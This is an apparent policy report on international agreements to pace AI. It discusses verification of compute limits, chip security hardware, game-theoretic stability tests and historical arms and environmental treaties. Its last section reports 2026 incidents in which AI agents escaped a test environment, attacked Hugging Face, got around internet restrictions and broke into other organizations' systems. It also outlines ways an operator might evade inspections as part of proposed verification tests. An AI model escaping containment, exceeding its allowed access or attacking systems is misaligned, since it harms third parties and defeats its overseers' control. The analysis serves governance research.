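An agreement to pace AI would have to cover large training runs, the use of unreleased systems inside companies, and improvements in algorithms. Large training runs are the easiest to see because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can show where a data center is, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

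Internal use is harder to detect. A company can use an unreleased system for its own research without leaving a trace in the market. Algorithmic progress is even harder to detect, since a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' notes and code. Such progress also weakens any limit on computing power. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer that kept to a fixed limit could train a system that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power.

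### When proof reveals too much

The state under inspection may refuse the monitoring that its rival needs. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states gain from a deal by avoiding arming and conflict, and the monitoring state can pass that gain to the other as a reward for compliance.

Suppose a secret weapons program costs 2 per period and has a 10 percent chance of success. Success would leave the cheater 100 better off than getting caught, so the expected gain from a period of cheating is 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8, before counting the lost reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward, worth 20, if the program succeeds, because the new weapons are then obvious, or if monitors discover the program first. If monitors have a probability *t* of discovering a program that hasn't yet succeeded, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9*t*) × 20. This equals the expected gain of 8 when *t* is one third.

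If the program's chance of success doubles to 20 percent, monitors need an 88 percent chance of discovering it, so a technology that moves faster needs much closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, above which inspections reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If inspections became that revealing once *t* passed 60 percent, a deal would be possible for the slower program but not for the faster one. Without this trade-off, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

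Iraq shows how harmful the trade-off can be. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that concealed those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to confirm that Iraq had suspended the programs would also have shown the United States how to reach Saddam.

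Between the world wars, the naval powers managed to limit battleships because spies could see them being built. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

American and Soviet negotiators agreed in the 1980s to ban intermediate-range missiles. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sensitive sites. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, in which inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones. This is an encouraging precedent for AI because better inspection methods made a deal possible between states that were still rivals.

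In her 2026 book, as summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that the domestic uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible.

### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied how the trade-off varies across 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much inspectors need to see. They also asked how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might discover.

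| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states can accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no deals |

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the last group, which they call the "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can organize deliveries or coordinate a drone attack. To check how it is used, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe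 therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against rules about how people use AI. Checking a limit on large training runs might require only a count of the chips, the hours they ran and the general type of work they did. Vaynman and Volpe reply that AI development lacks the choke points that made other technologies controllable, and they cite DeepSeek's success despite chip controls. But that success shows that a company can do well with limited access to chips, not that it can hide a very large number of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

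### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, instead of trying to limit AI itself. Military systems might carry cryptographic identifiers, run on special chips and isolated networks, and produce explanations of their decisions that people can audit. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow its rules to receive advanced military AI or security guarantees.

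Policy choices have created such differences before. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they kept missiles in remote underground silos but still launched space rockets from above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

Companies might join a certification scheme for commercial reasons. Governments could pay more for certified systems, as some buyers do for certified wood, or refuse to buy uncertified ones. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also enforce rules in ways companies can't, as customs agencies do for the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds.

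The identifiers show that a marked system is military, but an owner could cheat by leaving a military system unmarked. Vaynman and Volpe suggest audits to catch this, but an auditor who has to examine supposedly civilian systems faces the original trade-off again.

They also say that the cartel can work only if cheating gives a state a small, short-lived advantage and reaching AGI first doesn't let it eliminate its rivals. Aschenbrenner and others who want to outpace China expect the opposite, so the cartel would be least reliable in the situation that worries them most.

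A cartel could also protect its members from new competitors, a danger Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge for some forms of AI governance. American companies already face a lawsuit over their public support for a slowdown, and a formal cartel would expose them to more. But the biggest limitation for pacing is that members could follow every rule about military systems while racing to build more powerful civilian ones. The proposal could make a dangerous military buildup easier to notice, but Beijing couldn't use it to check whether an American company had paused.

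### Counting chips and checking their work

Aarne and Petrie describe a security processor that would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. In 2025 this was still a proposal, and they expected that early versions might not be trustworthy enough for rival governments.

The processor would need to be part of a larger system. An international body would keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers, and national intelligence agencies would look for undeclared ones. Representatives of rival blocs would watch production, and testers would take apart a random sample of finished devices. The registry would also have to cover older chips without the processor, since a government could stockpile them for a secret project.

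In one of Aarne and Petrie's examples, testers examine one device in every thousand. If they recognize every compromised device they examine, their chance of finding at least one depends on how many devices are compromised.

| Compromised devices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This would protect well against a secret training run, which needs many compromised chips. But a few compromised chips are enough to run or modify a model in forbidden ways, and a thief might need only one to copy a powerful model out of the system. Inspectors would have to rely on other safeguards against these violations, such as tamper-evident packaging and visits to data centers.

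Each country must also trust that its rival hasn't hidden a weakness in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in every device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still need to trust the device's enclosure, perhaps by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Like the missile sensor, this hardware could ease the trade-off by reporting only the answer to a narrow question. The owner would know exactly what information it was providing and could refuse an improper request. However, the processor would not reveal ideas that researchers had yet to run on a chip, and it often couldn't detect what people did with a model's answers. A government could also claim to have lost some chips and use them in secret. Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI chips could require regularly renewed operating licenses, so that missing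 chips would stop working.

### How much a cheat could gain

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation immediately. It has to catch violations early enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie turn this into a simple test for two rivals, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0. If one side cheats, the agreement collapses and a race begins, with a probability *d* of a catastrophe that is also worth 0 to both. If the first cheat then has a probability *q* of winning, the agreement is stable when

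*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1.

The table gives the highest value of *q* at which neither side gains by cheating.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Aarne and Petrie consider a value of 1.5 and a risk of at least 10 percent reasonable. With those figures, an agreement would be stable as long as cheating first gave a side less than about a 74 percent chance of winning. The result depends heavily on *W*. Evenly matched rivals who began racing at the same moment would each have a 50 percent chance of winning, so in the bottom row even instant detection wouldn't make an agreement stable.

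An agreement does better on this test if the first country to cheat gains less of an advantage. Aarne and Petrie compare an agreement in which chips only report violations with one in which chips refuse to break the rules. A country that secretly found a way around automatic enforcement could race while its rival's chips were still locked, whereas with reporting alone the rival could start racing as soon as it detected a violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect reporting to be more stable in most cases. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring dominance or cause a catastrophe, which they didn't consider plausible in 2025.

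A leader may not want to sign. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning a race, *W* is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The laggard could make up the difference with a concession worth 0.08. If the risk were above 17 percent, the leader would sign without a concession.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that assuming defeat is as bad as a catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are. If a safe defeat were worth 0.5, the highest tolerable *q* in the main example would fall from 74 to 61 percent, because a cheat would have less to fear from losing. If defeat were worth 0 but the winner had to give the loser 0.25 out of its 1.5, the tolerable *q* would rise to 86 percent, because the cheat would probably win and have to give up that share. However, a country that had just broken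 one agreement might not honor the agreement to share.

### When information makes a race worse

Monitoring can also reveal how close a rival is. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge sometimes increases the danger, but they assumed that the best-performing team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model. It uses "decisiveness" to measure how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 77 percent of the time.

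The closer states learn they are in capability, the more reason they have to cut corners. In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.9 and each state's capability ranges from 0 to 1.44. There, public information about capabilities makes the race safer than if each state knew only its own capability when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6.

The range of capabilities matters too. If the best performer always wins, enmity is still 0.9 and capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the model implies that publishing capabilities raises the risk of disaster from 30 to 38 percent. Publishing them lowered the risk in the earlier example of two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 0 to 1.

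Not knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of that buildup. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, but other causes could explain them.

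AI may be close to the dangerous end of this range. Decisiveness is high if more computing power reliably produces better systems. The United States and China may also be close enough for either to think that cutting corners would decide the race. But a state can prove that it has stayed below a limit without revealing everything it can do. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country has complied and keep its exact capabilities confidential, unless a false belief about those capabilities is driving the race.

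### A test that could settle the question

American and Chinese engineers could test whether verification is good enough by trying to defeat it. They could set up a data center in a neutral country and take turns as operator and inspector. The operator would try to disguise a forbidden training run as customer service, install compromised chips and smuggle out a model. The inspector would have to detect each attempt without knowing when it would happen.

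The operator would also plant secrets in the data center, such as a valuable algorithm or a weakness in a simulated defense network. Intelligence analysts from the inspecting country would then try to work out those secrets from everything the inspectors had learned. Verification would pass only if the inspectors caught the cheating and the analysts failed to uncover the secrets.

The engineers should agree on a passing score beforehand. Detection would have to be fast enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning below the limit in Aarne and Petrie's test, so the engineers would need to estimate how quickly a secret project could pull ahead. They would also need many trials, because even inspectors who caught all of 30 independent attempts could still be missing almost 10 percent of such attempts.

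The ability to find undeclared data centers would need a separate test. Each government could secretly assemble a cluster of chips on its own territory, tell a trusted third party where it was, and see how long its rival took to find it. If the clusters stayed hidden for longer than the tolerable delay, inspections of declared sites would not be enough to support a limit on training.

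## Why some agreements between rivals lasted and others failed

Even when rivals can check on each other, one of them may stop wanting the agreement. Governments have faced this problem over nuclear weapons, battleships, missile defenses and pollution. One proposed agreement never took effect, while others lasted for decades.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told delegates they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

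*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the Baruch Plan to an American report completed in March 1946. The report proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and run every atomic activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Baruch made the proposal harsher by calling for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and for no Security Council veto on atomic matters.

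Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. At that stage the United States would have given up little and could still have withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that Moscow held only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order a few days after Baruch's proposal. His plan required countries to destroy all bombs within three months, though only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators.

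Invented numbers can illustrate why the order mattered. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side. Moscow loses 4 if it reveals its mines and Washington then quits, while Washington loses 20 if it destroys its bombs and Moscow keeps building. Under Baruch's order, Moscow should agree only if it sees at least a 29 percent chance that Washington will finish the process. Under Gromyko's, Washington needs to see at least a 67 percent chance that Moscow will stop building. Small reciprocal steps lower both figures. If Moscow risked only 0.4 at the first step, a 4 percent chance would be enough to justify taking it. Small steps suit handing over bombs, which a government can do a few at a time, better than revealing mines, whose locations can't be made secret again.

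A better sequence of steps probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them leverage over Moscow and expected to keep their monopoly for years. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors. Soviet spying and disputes over Eastern Europe and Iran had also damaged trust. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet government willing to accept a junior role.

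The danger of nuclear weapons was vivid less than a year after Hiroshima, but it didn't align the American and Soviet governments. Each worried more about the other having an advantage than about an arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval powers had an easier problem in 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. Britain was in debt from the First World War, and Japan was spending close to a third of its budget on its navy. Each government would rather accept a limit that applied to everyone than pay for another arms race.

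The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some still under construction, and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans and British promised not to add fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan dominant in its own waters.

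The treaty had no inspectors and no formal penalties. A country that built too many battleships could expect its rivals to notice and build more of their own. Cheating on a ship's weight was easier. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom report in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were 20 percent larger than announced, and that two American aircraft carriers weighed almost 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. They also list the battleship *Yamato* as a violation, but Japan started building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on some it knew about or suspected.

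These violations mattered less than the competition the treaty still allowed. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them. In 1930 the three largest naval powers closed much of this gap with a second treaty.

The limits ended because Japan's aims changed. A fleet three-fifths the size of the American one was enough to defend Japan, but not to build an empire in China against American opposition. After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, officers who rejected the ratio gained influence. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The other powers could threaten only a naval race in response, and Japan's leaders had decided to accept one.

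### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals, so neither had to give up a monopoly or catch up under inspection. They signed their first agreements on strategic weapons in Moscow that May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of the plan's failure in 1946, appeared soon afterward to guide the next round of talks.

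The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Both governments expected that if one side built a nationwide defense, the other would add warheads, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Both would then spend more and be no safer. The main penalty for breaking the treaty was therefore a larger enemy arsenal.

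Satellites made large-scale cheating hard to hide. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The treaty also outlived President Reagan's plan for a missile shield and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The United States gave up little by staying in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for much of the time it was in force. It had closed its only permitted missile defense site in 1976, months after the site became fully operational, because it wasn't worth the expense. By 2001 the United States had a reason to want defenses, because President Bush was worried about a small number of missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had never been party to the treaty. Russia could also no longer afford an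 arms race. Bush gave six months' notice that December, and the United States left in June 2002.

Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force. It later developed weapons to get past American defenses, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo that Fearon mentions. So leaving did eventually hurt the United States somewhat, but the harm was too distant and uncertain to stop it.

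### The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and members made it much more expensive for countries to stay out. Ten years later, governments tried to limit greenhouse gases through the Kyoto Protocol. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2019) contrasts Reagan's statement welcoming the Senate's unanimous approval of Montreal with a later statement opposing Kyoto that cited a 95–0 Senate vote.

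Countries had better incentives to cooperate on the Montreal Protocol. Ozone loss harms every country, largely through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals that cause it was fairly cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would be worth far more to the United States than they cost, even if no other country adopted them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the replacements. They therefore gained a new market as the old one closed.

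The members then added incentives of their own. Poorer countries got more time to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries covered their costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members also agreed not to trade the restricted chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat was credible because a ban would also help members by keeping production from moving to countries without limits. Barrett says they never had to carry it out. Every country had joined by 2009, and the protocol is still in force.

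The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut emissions by about 5 percent on average in 2008–12 but set no limits for developing countries. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute, and a country that cut its emissions could lose industry to one that didn't. The United States never ratified the protocol. Russia and several of its neighbors joined with allowances well above their emissions, because their industries had shrunk since 1990.

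Kyoto's penalty was also weak because it relied on the offending country to punish itself. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But the next limit needed that country's consent, so it could demand a looser one or refuse to take part. Barrett compares this with a dispute over American steel tariffs at the World Trade Organization, where the injured party controlled the penalty. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush dropped the steel tariffs in 2003 before the European ones took effect.

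Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, warned within a year of the negotiations that the agreement might not achieve its promised reductions. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target, and in 2011 it announced its withdrawal. Japan and Russia accepted no limits for the second period, which ended in 2020. The countries that stayed in for the first period met their limits, several by buying other countries' surplus allowances.

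### What compliance and membership can hide

Kyoto's members could comply without much effect on global emissions. Downs and colleagues think this problem is common. They were answering scholars who saw that governments usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes, which can stay few even if the orchestra rehearses less, as long as it switches to easier music. Governments can likewise keep their treaties by choosing easier ones.

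They therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their tariff model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating by suspending the agreement. Suspending it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent tariff cut. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, and even permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

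The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have reduced missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, in line with both sides' plans. Later treaties required much larger cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as exceptions because the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaties.

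They also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, since most of the early cuts in CFCs came before governments ratified it. They quote a 1994 comment by Barrett that the protocol might not have improved much on what countries would have done without it. By 2008 he thought it had made "a huge difference". The two judgments may describe different stages, because the original limits were modest and members tightened them repeatedly once the trade restrictions and payments were in place.

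An agreement on oil pollution shows more directly how enforcement can help. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers often discharged many times the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check, and let ports detain ships that lacked a certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Proposals to put security hardware on AI chips also rely on equipment being easier to inspect than behavior.

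An agreement's depth also affects how to interpret violations. Downs and colleagues say the naval treaty had more compliance problems than any other arms agreement, but they also call it the most ambitious. An AI agreement that companies sometimes broke could still slow a race more than one that nobody had any reason to break.

Membership, like compliance, can be a misleading measure of an agreement's success. Barrett (1994) concludes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that when many countries share a resource, agreements without an outside enforcer can achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately. In a simplified example of the reasoning, a hundred countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each cut costs the country making it 2.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. No country cuts alone, but members of an agreement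 cut whenever this benefits them as a group.

Three countries will form a stable agreement. Each member gains 3 from the group's cuts and loses 2.5 by making its own, for a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, because each cut would bring them a joint benefit of only 2, less than the 2.5 lost by making it. A fourth country would rather stay out, where it gets 3 without cutting, than join and get 1.5. The agreement captures only 3 percent of what full cooperation would be worth.

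If a cut costs 97.5 instead, the same reasoning produces a stable agreement with 98 members. Each member's net gain is only 0.5, and even full cooperation would bring each country only 2.5. Many countries join because the gains are so small that the agreement would not be worth keeping if any member left.

The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by using a trade ban to change the payoffs. In the example with three members, a country that left a full agreement of 100 countries would save 1.5, so it would stay if it would also lose more than 1.5 in trade by leaving. A trade ban is much weaker when few countries have joined, so such an agreement needs enough important members at the start.

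Barrett also studies repeated play, and he adds the condition that punishers must still want to carry out a punishment when the time comes. This weakens the threats discussed earlier in this report. Two rivals who threaten to defect forever after a breach would both do better by forgiving each other, so each may doubt the threat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a more believable punishment is for the cheat to cooperate for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, so it has no reason to forgive early. This punishment works only if both sides put a weight of at least two-thirds on the next round, instead of the one-half needed when the threat is to defect forever.

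With a hundred countries, punishing one that leaves an agreement is harder because the countries that resume polluting in response also hurt themselves. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing doesn't have this problem. If a cut costs 1.5 and there are only two countries, neither gains by leaving the agreement, because the other would then stop cutting too. Barrett's result is therefore more discouraging for a worldwide AI treaty than for a deal between the two leading states.

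### Comparing the agreements

The table compares the five agreements on the conditions that seem most likely to explain how long they lasted.

| Agreement | Aligned payoffs | Side payments | Verification | Stable power and aims | Penalty for outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Weak | Peaceful atomic technology | Too intrusive for Moscow | No | None for refusing to join | No agreement |
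| Naval treaty | Strong at first | Limits on Pacific bases | Good for numbers, poor for weights | Until the early 1930s | A naval race | Nearly 15 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Strong at first | None | Good, by satellite | Until the 1990s | More enemy missiles, a threat that weakened | 30 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Strong | Fund for poorer countries | Good enough to track production and trade | Little affected | Trade ban | Still in force |
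| Kyoto Protocol | Weak | Surplus allowances and some project funding | Good for most emissions | No, as China's emissions grew quickly | None | Limits ended in 2020 |

In all three agreements that lasted, the payoffs initially favored restraint. Two of them ended when one party's aims changed and the others could do little to make it stay. Only the Montreal Protocol combined payments with a penalty that members would benefit from imposing. This suggests that aligned payoffs may be enough to start an agreement, but not to sustain it if a powerful member's aims change.

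That is a reasonable hypothesis, but five agreements are too few to establish it. If coin tosses decided whether each agreement met each of the five conditions, there would be about a 15 percent chance that at least one condition matched success and failure exactly. The conditions also occur together. Montreal had both cheaper substitutes and stronger penalties than Kyoto, so comparing the two can't show how much the penalties contributed. These are also famous cases, chosen partly because their outcomes are clear.

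Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how decision-makers behaved instead of relying on the outcome. The cases are more useful as counterexamples. The Baruch Plan failed despite a grave shared danger, so such a danger isn't always enough to produce cooperation. The naval treaty shows that rivals can accept limits that require sacrifice without an outside enforcer.

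### Where AI differs

Members of an AI agreement may have much less time to respond when one of them quits. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which was useful warning for its rivals because a battleship took years to build. The United States didn't install its first interceptors in Alaska until 2004, two years after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. An AI company could start a larger training run on the day it left an agreement, or during the notice period if nobody was monitoring it. Notice would protect the other members only if they could detect such a run and restart their own work quickly.

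Governments controlled the weapons in the three military cases, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI already has great economic value and that newcomers can enter the field more easily than they could enter nuclear technology. Montreal is the closest precedent, but a company that delays a powerful model has no obvious substitute to sell. It might gain if governments excluded competitors with weaker safeguards from their markets. Such a rule would be credible because, like Montreal's trade ban, it would benefit the members' own companies. However, governments could also use it to keep out safe competitors.

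AI would differ most from earlier arms races if it gave one side a victory that nobody could reverse. Russia could still destroy the United States after the missile treaty ended, so it could safely respond mildly. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, and in 2021 they saw no obvious point at which the value of AI would similarly level off. If there is such a point, rivals could leave an AI agreement and later negotiate another, as the naval and nuclear powers did. If there isn't, the talks of 1946 are a better precedent than the two arms treaties that lasted, because many American officials in 1946 believed they already had what some called "the winning weapon".

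## How AI developers and governments have kept their commitments

Most of the promises companies and governments have made about AI are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last as long as the naval or ozone treaties. But some have already become inconvenient, and how the major actors responded is an early sign of how far their objectives are aligned.

### Concern and willingness to pay for safety

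Many Americans were worried about advanced AI by 2023. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a YouGov poll from that year in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults that May, 61 percent thought AI posed risks to humanity. About 60 percent of the public supported a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a prohibition the institute supports.

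More people supported a pause than worried about extinction. Some supporters may have had other worries, but it is also easy to tell a pollster that companies should slow down. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would still want a pause if it delayed new medicines, or if China didn't pause too.

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The survey predates today's systems, and many people with such fears still build AI for a living.

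Company leaders have also expressed concern without slowing down. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he launched his own AI company within months. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built much more powerful systems.

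President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risks the next month, and several governments then set up safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so official concern grew less steadily than *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests.

### Promises to pause alone

Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't make its systems adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead.

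This policy makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race. But if every company adopted it, at most one could have the lead that would oblige it to pause, and in a close race none would. A company that promised to pause if its rivals also paused would be just as cautious about being exploited, but such promises could lead all of them to stop.

OpenAI's charter contains a "merge and assist" clause, which would require OpenAI to stop competing with a company that came closer to building AGI safely, and to give that company its resources. Tech Brew reports that Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, pushed for the clause. But companies have no agreed way to decide who is closer. OpenAI's leaders now also say that competition prevents a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with giving OpenAI's resources to the leading company.

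A company that judges its own danger thresholds can also cross one before it acts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that does AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a separate analysis of where the company stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

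### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August. It paused more work on its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training after its models broke into other organizations' systems.

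These pauses delayed the companies' work, but they came after failures in the companies' own systems. This suggests that the companies feared more accidents, or the lawsuits and regulation that might follow, rather than that either would hold back because a rival had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports one such lawsuit, which California filed against OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

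One company's pause also did not stop the other. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The second date is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down, although he did not ask for a halt.

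METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible once it allows for other uncertainties, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Because the estimate covers a whole year, it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after September 12.

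METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it. An agreement that limited only chips would therefore not have addressed it. The acceleration also means that companies give up more progress when they delay. At twice the old speed, the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November gives up as much as a twelve-week delay would have before. This makes Anthropic's delay the strongest evidence so far that a leading company will make a sacrifice, but it is too recent to show what Anthropic would do if a rival pulled ahead.

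### Matching promises on outside evaluators

Amodei's September proposal had three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would finally extend that coordination worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

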